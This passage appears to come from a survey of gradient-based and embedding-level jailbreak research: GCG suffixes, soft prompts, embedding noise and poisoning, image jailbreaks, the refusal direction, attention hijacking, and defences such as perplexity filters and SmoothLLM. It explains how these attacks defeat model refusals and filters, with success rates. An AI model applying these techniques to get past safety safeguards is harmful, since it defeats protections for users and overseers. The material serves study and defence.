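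The second method, GBDA, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). It gives every vocabulary token a score at each position and turns the scores into probabilities. It then feeds the model a mixture of embeddings, weighted by randomly perturbed versions of these probabilities. As a setting called the temperature falls towards zero, the mixture approaches a single token. Because the scores can change smoothly, ordinary gradient methods can adjust them. After the search, the attacker draws actual tokens from the probabilities and tests them. Some draws fail even after a successful search, because the search only minimised an approximation of the attacker's objective.

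Both methods worked on their original tasks. With eight tokens, PEZ could describe a picture to an image generator almost as well as a captioning tool that used about 77. GBDA altered news articles while keeping them close to the originals in meaning, and this cut the accuracy of a news classifier based on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

PEZ and GBDA mostly failed as jailbreaks. When Zou and colleagues tested them in 2023 with a separate suffix for each harmful request, PEZ succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and GBDA 4%, and neither ever succeeded on Llama 2. Their universal suffixes worked on at most 6% of new requests on Vicuna and 1% on Llama 2. GCG succeeded at least 56% of the time in every one of these tests. When the goal was to make Vicuna produce an exact string, PEZ ended with an average loss of 2.3 and GBDA 2.9, compared with 0.1 for GCG.

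GCG had more computation than PEZ and GBDA: it tested 512 candidates per step, while they each developed 16 sequences in parallel. But another laboratory's paper, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), also found that PEZ underperformed for jailbreaks. The near-total success of soft prompts therefore gives little indication of what someone limited to typing can do.

### Who can feed embeddings to a model?

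Anyone who has downloaded a model can use a soft prompt on it, but they can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning has the practical advantage that the altered model will answer ordinary typed requests from anybody. There are other options too, and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on six open models of up to nine billion parameters.

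Two of the six complied with nearly every harmful request without any attack. For the other four, the table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which each method obtained an unsafe reply at least once:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-4-mini | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 13 | 16 | 56 |
| Suffix search (I-GCG) | 44 | 78 | 65 | 77 |
| Soft prompt | 58 | 95 | 75 | 88 |
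| Removing the internal signal for refusal | 92 | 94 | 96 | 93 |
| Random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The soft prompt beat the suffix search on all four, but removing the refusal signal beat the soft prompt on three. That method finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and subtracts it whenever the model processes a harmful request.

The last row shows the new method, in which Dubey and colleagues added random numbers to the embeddings of the request, read the reply, and repeated this with new random numbers until an attempt worked. The method used no gradient and typically took less than a minute per request, compared with about 12 minutes for the suffix search.

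The noise reached 100% with no limit on runs. It could have as many per request as it needed, up to 160 on the Qwen model, while the other methods had 20. Within 20 runs, it succeeded on 93% of requests to Qwen, slightly below the soft prompt. Dubey and colleagues also chose the amount of noise for each model by trying several amounts on harmful requests. Some of the requests that only noise got through are mild, such as one for a bot that recommends stocks. Even so, a person with the weights evidently doesn't need a carefully optimised soft prompt to get past a refusal, since it is only one of several easy ways to do so. Soft prompts may be more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model still contains.

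A different attacker might tamper with a model before other people download it. In *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first searches for changes to the embeddings of dangerous words, such as "bomb", that make the model answer requests containing them. The attacker then uploads the original weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, along with a stored list of these changes and a small program. When a user's request matches an entry in the list, the program alters the embedding before the rest of the model processes it.

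This search doesn't need gradients either. Yuan and colleagues gradually increased a single number in the embeddings of harmful requests to Llama 2. As the number increased, the replies tended to change from refusals to a mix that included harmful answers, and then to text about something else, because the altered embedding no longer conveyed the original word's meaning. The search looks for values in the middle range, where harmful answers appear. On six open models and 150 harmful requests, it succeeded 96.43% of the time on average. The attack changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so scanning them doesn't detect it.

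The victim is less clear. Someone who downloads a model and asks it for something harmful isn't a victim, because they get what they wanted and could have chosen a model that doesn't refuse. The more plausible victim is a business that believes the model is safe and offers it to customers. But the attack only works if the business runs the attacker's program, and an attacker who can run programs on a company's server may profit more from other attacks than from disabling refusals.

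The remaining candidate is a user of somebody else's server. Common software allows embeddings as input. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for a popular program that runs open models on servers, an operator can turn the feature on with one setting. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in the company's own server software, but only through vLLM. NVIDIA recommends it partly for privacy, because a customer can send numbers instead of sensitive text, though this would also leave a text filter with no text to check.

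One of vLLM's two interfaces inserts the embeddings into a chat message and adds the usual template around them. The other applies no template, so the user has to supply the whole prompt as embeddings. An attacker using it therefore also controls the system prompt and the markers between speakers, which a chatbot's user normally can't change.

The documentation tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because badly formed embeddings can crash the server. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a notice published in November 2025 in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a worse flaw: specially made embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and potentially let the sender run code on it. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the developers' fix only turned the feature off by default, and the server could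 still crash if an operator turned it back on. The security company Rapid7 lists a later flaw, fixed in version 0.26.0, that let simultaneous requests bypass the new check.

These are ordinary software bugs that have nothing to do with refusals, but they give operators a strong reason to keep strangers away from the feature. A user with access still needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradients for a soft prompt, and could usually jailbreak the copy instead. The server would be worth attacking mainly if its model had access to something the copy didn't, such as a company's files.

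### Images as a continuous input

Many chatbots accept pictures, which give ordinary users one continuous input. Users can't choose the resulting embeddings freely, but they can influence them by adjusting the pixels, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023.

Such attacks still work on small open models. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that researchers at Florida International University nearly doubled the number of harmful replies from BLIP-2, an open model, by making tiny changes to pictures. A person looking at one of the altered pictures would just see a panda or a traffic light.

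An attacker who can't access a commercial chatbot's gradients must make the picture on an open model and hope it also works on the chatbot. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined more than 40 models and found such transfer very difficult to achieve. Even between models that started from identical weights, transfer was only partial after further training, and it failed when one model had one stage of vision training and the other had two. One suggested explanation is that an image has so many adjustable numbers that the search can exploit details that exist in only one model.

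Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, had more success by restricting the search. They rotated, resized and moved the picture at random while optimising it, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A pattern had to survive these constraints to be useful, and the pictures began to contain shapes resembling letters. The researchers also rewarded replies close in meaning to the target, even if the wording differed.

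They optimised a single picture on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on other models with requests from AdvBench. On four other open models, it succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 6% without any attack. Part of the increase came from the accompanying text, which told the model how to begin its reply and succeeded 25% of the time on its own. Adding a picture made without the restrictions raised this only to 30%, which fits the earlier failures.

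The effect on commercial models was smaller. The same method raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, so each increase is about five to seven requests. Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from this test. All three models were among their developers' small, cheap ones, and in the experiments on open models, pictures generally transferred less well to larger targets.

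They also compared their picture with FigStep, which needs no gradient and writes the harmful request into an image as words. On the SafeBench benchmark, FigStep succeeded 67% of the time and the optimised picture 71%, across five open models that were not used in the optimisation. FigStep needs a new image for each request, but it did better on two of the five models.

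## Why does a meaningless string change the model's answer?

GCG searches only for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, yet the model often goes on to write the whole harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) attribute this to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the later ones much as they were. Other researchers have studied models' internals to learn how a suffix changes those first tokens and whether it has other effects.

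### The first few words of a refusal

When Qi and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and the words "but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

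Text that opens with a refusal rarely continues with instructions, and a base model has already learned this from ordinary writing. Developers can therefore make a model look safe just by making refusal phrases likely. Qi and colleagues tested whether they had done so by comparing the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position in harmful answers. The two differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a new defence, still describes current models this way.

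Safety training is fragile if it only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts it, multiplied by the probability that the model continues once it has started. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, which gives 0.72. If training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product is 0.0009 and the model seems safe. A suffix that raises the first number back to 0.8 returns the product to 0.72.

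Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Training on ratings has a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for continuing.

They tested this explanation by training Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the prefilling attacks, the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves.

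| Attack | Original Llama 2 | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The fall in GCG's success rate is good evidence that suffixes exploit shallow training. But GCG still worked on almost a fifth of requests to a model that nearly always recovered from a harmful opening. Some difference is expected, because the new training examples closely resembled prefilling attacks. Even so, the remaining successes suggest that a suffix does more than produce a harmful opening.

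### How the suffix dominates attention

A language model processes its input in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Attention, the part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, consists of many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activations at the last token of the chat template, so a suffix can affect that prediction only through attention.

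Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on a single request, and then tested each on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Almost every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Blocking attention to the reply's affirmative opening only occasionally made a difference.

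This result could mean that the suffix needs the template tokens only to produce the affirmative opening, so Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template still made over 60% of the jailbreaks fail. The suffix therefore also affects what the model writes after the opening, which fits the jailbreaks that still succeeded in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

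In the reverse experiment, they took failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt text hadn't changed.

To measure how much a suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. At the last template token, a layer's attention output is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. If a is the total and s is the part that comes from the suffix, then:

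dominance of the suffix = (s · a) / (a · a)

Suppose the total is (4, 2), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix and (1, 1) from everything else. The suffix's dominance is (3×4 + 1×2) / (4×4 + 2×2) = 14/20, or 0.7. The rest of the input has a dominance of 0.3, and the scores always add up to 1.

Across the upper half of the layers, successful GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other text that Ben-Tov and colleagues put in the same place. That text included random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that pressed the model to cooperate. With the successful suffixes, the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. The researchers call this hijacking.

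More universal suffixes tended to hijack more strongly. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.) The researchers chose layer 20 because it had the highest correlation, but the result was similar on requests they hadn't used to make that choice. The relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful jailbreaks. Still, most of the variation in universality remains unexplained.

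Strengthening hijacking makes suffixes more universal, which is evidence that hijacking causes some of their universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Each suffix was still made for one request, but the average suffix worked on 20.9% of requests to Gemma 2, compared with 11.2% without the added term. The average rose from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

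They also tried weakening it. While the model ran, they took the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and cut the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the change would work against a search that took it into account.

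Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes but doesn't identify its effect. For example, a long formatting instruction could in principle dominate the template tokens without stopping the model from refusing.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found part of the answer. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group, at each layer and each template token after the instruction. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate for the refusal direction:

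r = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless)

Researchers found candidate directions by averaging models' activations, then kept the one that best switched refusal on and off in a separate set of instructions. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B responded to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous. Researchers still use this averaging method on newer models, including Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

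Arditi and colleagues then ran a small Qwen model on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activations at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix lowered this alignment to roughly the level measured on harmless instructions, while the random suffix left it high.

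They also examined the eight attention heads that normally add most to this signal. Adding the suffix shifted most of these heads' attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix, and they then added much less to the signal. Attention and the refusal direction may therefore be two parts of one process, in which the suffix weakens the signal by drawing these heads' attention away from the harmful content. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one suffix on one model.

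A 2026 conference paper, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, links adversarial suffixes to attention sinks across several models and suffix attacks. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention, as punctuation and template tokens often do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, and their effects add up across layers to weaken the refusal signal. Amplifying these tokens' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and damping it cut success by up to 84%. These maximums don't show how large the typical effect is.

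Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the refusal direction on a much larger scale. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, 100 for every request, and tried them on requests other than the one used in the search. For each pairing, they calculated how far the suffix lowered the refusal signal, which they call the suffix push:

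push = refusal signal without the suffix − refusal signal with it

A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. This would be expected if suffixes act on refusal in general and depend little on the topic.

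Some correlation between push and success is almost inevitable, because a suffix that stops refusals will usually weaken a signal that controls them. Ball and colleagues tested the link directly and found only small effects. When they rewarded push during the search on Llama 3.2, the success rate on 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and the heaviest rewards made the attack less successful than it was with no reward. Rewording requests to weaken their refusal signal also helped only slightly.

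*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* dropped the affirmative opening from the loss entirely. Its search looks for a suffix that brings the refusal signal close to zero. One version targets a single layer and token, while another averages the squared signal over every layer and token. Each search ran for 200 steps on Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of replies without a stock refusal phrase and the percentages that two automatic judges classified as harmful.

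| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix lowering the signal at one place | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Suffix lowering the signal everywhere | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Erasing the direction inside the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Lowering the signal everywhere works best as measured by the phrase check, and this may mean that refusal is spread across the model. Another explanation in the paper is simply that a loss covering more of the model gives the search more information.

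The harmfulness scores are a bigger problem for the idea that the refusal direction fully explains jailbreaks. The suffixes removed most refusal phrases but produced almost no harmful answers, whereas erasing the direction produced many. Perhaps the suffixes weakened the refusal signal too little, or disturbed the model so much that it neither refused nor answered. Ordinary GCG also scored zero for harmfulness, so these short searches don't show what a longer one could do.

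The same paper reports that a different search, aimed at the affirmative opening, succeeded less often on larger Gemma 3 models. By the phrase check, the success rate was 57.7% for the model with one billion parameters, 33.6% for four billion and 0% for twelve billion. The paper suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more directions. But this experiment didn't measure refusal directions, and the larger models may instead have needed longer searches.

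### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

There is evidence that a model still represents a request as harmful, even if the suffix reduces the request's influence on its answer. Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which suffixes did little to change a model's internal representation of harmfulness, whereas they found that suffixes did change the representation of refusal. Both results could be correct if a model represents harm and refusal separately.

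In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined two Llama models on requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered under attack. During the attacks, some attention heads, mostly in early layers, lost their usual response to harmful requests. Others, in the middle layers, responded at least as strongly as before. Switching off eight of the early heads, without any attack text, raised compliance from 0% to over 95%.

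The middle layers therefore still carried a signal of harm while the model was complying. With the single suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, by contrast, the signal at the last token looked much as it did for harmless requests. The difference may come from the choice of attacks, since Yin and colleagues combined GCG with readable jailbreaks and kept only 378 successful pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They also note that although suppressing the eight heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, real attacks may work in other ways.

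*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related effect later in the reply. If someone inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through an answer, the activations at those tokens clearly distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its activations contain the information it would need to stop, as the theory of shallow alignment predicts.

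### Are the strings really meaningless?

Parts of some suffixes make sense. Zou and colleagues printed a fragment that reads roughly as an instruction to repeat the first sentence with a word of agreement in front, which is very close to the search's objective. The search produced this instruction one swap at a time, without anyone writing it in. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised for several requests and models together. Another typical fragment mentions sentences, grammar and a colon without forming a clear instruction.

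Asking a model in plain English to start by agreeing is much less effective than adding a suffix, which suggests that the suffix is not just a garbled version of that request. When Zou and colleagues asked for an affirmative opening in plain English, the success rate rose only from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. It stayed at zero on the other three commercial models they tested. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured much lower dominance scores for a handwritten jailbreak that demanded an affirmative opening and cooperation, meaning that it influenced the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes did.

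GCG suffixes may differ from handwritten jailbreaks only in degree. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that handwritten jailbreaks also hijack attention fairly strongly. On most of the models they tested, starting GCG's search from a handwritten jailbreak made the resulting suffixes more universal by about as much as rewarding attention did.

Individual tokens can also influence the model's answer without forming a sentence. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used gradient searches to find gibberish that makes models produce particular texts, most of them harmless. The gibberish often contained relevant tokens, such as "wiki" when the target was a Wikipedia article or "title" when it was a news headline. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke activations down into simpler components and found that certain tokens within a suffix had an especially large effect on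 the components linked to refusal. Its suffixes came from another attack because GCG didn't work on the models it studied.

Models process gibberish somewhat differently from ordinary prose. *Talking Nonsense* found that activations for gibberish prompts formed clusters separate from those for natural language. Gibberish that produced harmful text was also no harder to find than gibberish that produced harmless text, which the paper takes as a sign that safety training doesn't extend to such unusual input. But unfamiliar text is not enough by itself to stop a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues used random nonsense suffixes as a control, the refusal signal stayed high.

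## How does the text differ from what people write, and can a filter catch it?

Language models assign a very low probability to the jumbled text of a GCG suffix, so a filter can flag it. In 2023, such filters caught almost every suffix that researchers tried. Avoiding false alarms was harder, because ordinary users also send text that a model can't easily predict.

### Why the search produces gibberish

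*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that GCG's loss does not reward fluent text. A readable suffix can score just as well as an unreadable one, but far fewer suffixes are readable.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary writing allows 20 plausible choices for each token, then 20^20, or about 10^26, of those strings are readable, which is one in 10^64. The true number of choices varies from word to word, but readable strings would be a tiny fraction of the total on any reasonable estimate.

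The search also changes one token at a time, and most single-token changes to a sentence break its grammar. GCG would often have to pass through unreadable suffixes to get from one readable suffix to another, and nothing in the loss would steer the search back to readable text.

### Measuring how surprising a text is

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens:

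perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign, and takes the exponential of the result.

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

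Text with a low perplexity score is predictable but not necessarily meaningful. GCG's starting suffix, a row of identical punctuation marks, leaves a prompt's perplexity below 18 because repetition is easy to predict.

A text's perplexity also depends on the model used to calculate it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, report that the same collection of Wikipedia text had an average perplexity of 114 on Vicuna and 2,277 on a version of Mistral. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be useless on another, one reason Boreiko and colleagues prefer a measure based on counts of word sequences. Still, GCG prompts had much higher perplexity than ordinary text on every model Zhou and colleagues tested, averaging about 47,800 across four models, compared with 744 for the Wikipedia text.

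A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short suffix in a long message. Suppose 80 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 10 are followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. Because the perplexity formula averages logarithms, the whole prompt scores 10^1.6, or about 40. If the filter scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens, the last two windows score 10,000 each.

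Zhou and colleagues measured this dilution with suffixes from their own variant of GCG. Adding readable text lowered the prompts' average perplexity from about 49,100 to 1,170, not far above that of the Wikipedia text. They did not test these prompts against a filter that checks perplexity in windows, where the extra text would have helped much less. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further than windows and looks for suspicious individual tokens.

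### The first filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They optimised 20-token GCG suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on both and on three other models. They tested two filters, one that scored the whole prompt and one that scored it in windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window scored too high. They set each filter's threshold at the highest score of any AdvBench request without a suffix.

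The window filter caught every GCG prompt. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of them on one model, ChatGLM, and none on the others.

Both filters also flagged harmless requests. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the window filter 8.9%. The window filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16.2% on Guanaco.

Attacks are presumably rare, so at these rates most flagged messages would be harmless. If one message in 10,000 contained a suffix, a filter that caught every suffix and flagged 8.9% of everything else would flag about 890 harmless messages for each attack. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to refuse so many requests. They suggested checking flagged messages further, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

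The next test used an attacker who knew about the filter and added a penalty for high perplexity to the usual loss. With a small penalty, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but the window filter still caught most of them. With a larger penalty, the attack did no better than sending the request without a suffix.

Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. The table gives percentages for suffixes optimised with the small penalty:

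| Length of suffix | Jailbreak succeeded | Passed the window filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |

If an attack's chance of success didn't depend on whether it passed the filter, about 17% of ten-token attacks would both succeed and pass the filter, compared with 9% of five-token attacks and 5% of 20-token attacks. The true figures could be lower, because the suffixes with the most natural text may also be the least likely to work.

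Jain and colleagues gave this attacker the same amount of computation that Zou and colleagues used, 513,000 runs of a model. They argued that computation is a more realistic limit than visibility, since people don't usually check what others send to a language model. They concluded that the search methods of 2023 were too weak to meet both goals at once, and warned that this might change.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes adversarial prompts with much lower perplexity than natural ones. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. The 2023 results therefore show how a filter performs against an attacker who ignores it or has only an early search method.

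### Short messages, code and spelling mistakes

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except those that still had the starting suffix. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, so a filter that flags high perplexity would also raise false alarms.

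High perplexity scores were especially common for single words and short phrases, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or a language other than English. A short message gives the model little context for predicting the next token, and one odd token has a large effect on the average. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the last letter of "This film is good" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

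A GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a complete request as well as a suffix, whereas many of the strangest ordinary prompts were very short. Length therefore helps a filter distinguish attacks from strange but ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on just two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

In the test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. Its published scores imply at most a few false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. It scored 99.1% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, while a perplexity threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6%.

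However, the classifier was trained on GCG prompts generated with the default settings, which an attacker can change. It also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test.

### What ordinary users send

Most of the ordinary prompts in that study came from datasets built for training or testing models, and only 6,994 came from people's conversations with GPT-4. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they needed more real interactions.

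Several large collections of such interactions now exist. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. Only 53% of the messages and replies were in English, while 13% were in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In a sample of English conversations, 6.7% began with a coding request and 6.1% with a mathematical one.

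Other collections are also multilingual. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) has a million conversations in more than 150 languages. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbot platforms and 95 languages, with English making up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%.

Many messages mix code with ordinary language. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that 82,843 WildChat conversations, about 8%, contain code. The dataset's automatic labels put 48,391 of these in English, but a second check with the code removed found only 34,478. Mixed text evidently causes errors in other language software too.

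Length may also be a less reliable clue in real traffic. The average WildChat message has 296 tokens, but the standard deviation is 1,609, so some messages are extremely long. A user who pastes a long error log or a table of figures sends text that is both long and hard to predict, like a GCG prompt.

These collections show how varied messages are, but not how many a filter would flag. The share flagged could well exceed the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues measured, because their thresholds came from AdvBench's short English requests. But a better model would assign much of this traffic lower perplexity than GPT-2 does. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and gives less stable probabilities for other languages. A newer multilingual model should therefore produce fewer false alarms on Russian or Chinese,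 though it would predict a misspelt three-word message little better than GPT-2 does.

### Small changes that break a suffix

Adversarial suffixes are also brittle, meaning small changes often stop them working. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) took GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and altered some characters at random. With the most effective kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters cut the success rate to below 1%. The Llama 2 suffixes averaged 95 characters, so this meant changing about ten.

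The suffix is probably fragile because the search chose particular tokens, and changing one letter can split a word into different tokens with different embeddings. A person's request still works after a typing error because the model's training text contains many misspelt words, but that text contains nothing like the suffix.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the characters the same but split some tokens into smaller pieces, which lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Splitting tokens didn't help on a third model, Falcon.

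Paraphrasing the prompt had a larger effect. When ChatGPT reworded each prompt first, the attack's success rate fell to 5% on Vicuna and 33% on Guanaco, about the same as without a suffix. But rewording also made the models' answers to ordinary requests roughly 10% to 15% worse. An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights may also be able to get around this defense. Jain and colleagues found an input that Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, turned into an adversarial string they had chosen.

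Even small changes to the chat template can make a suffix less effective. Zhou and colleagues tested their Llama 2 suffixes with a newer version of the template, which had an extra space and a slightly different beginning. Nearly 60% of the successful suffixes became much less effective. An attacker usually can't see the exact template of a commercial chatbot, so an attack can fail even if the developer has done nothing to stop it.

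SmoothLLM defends against suffixes by exploiting their brittleness. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters in each one, so it doesn't need to know whether there is a suffix or where it is. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. SmoothLLM then returns an answer from whichever group is larger, the harmful or the harmless.

The vote can turn a partly effective change into a strong defence. Suppose each altered copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. With ten copies, a harmful majority needs at least six such answers, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. But if a readable jailbreak survives the changes 80% of the time, the vote works against the defender, because the chance of a harmful majority is 97%.

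SmoothLLM worked well against GCG. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters changed, it cut the attack's success rate from 52% to between 3% and 11% on Llama 2, and from 98% to between 14% and 40% on Vicuna, depending on the kind of change. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models when the changes replaced individual characters.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM, which did no better. GCG cannot calculate a gradient through SmoothLLM's random character changes, so they had to attack an approximation of it. This result is weaker evidence, because a different approximation might have worked better.

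SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes readable jailbreaks. It cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

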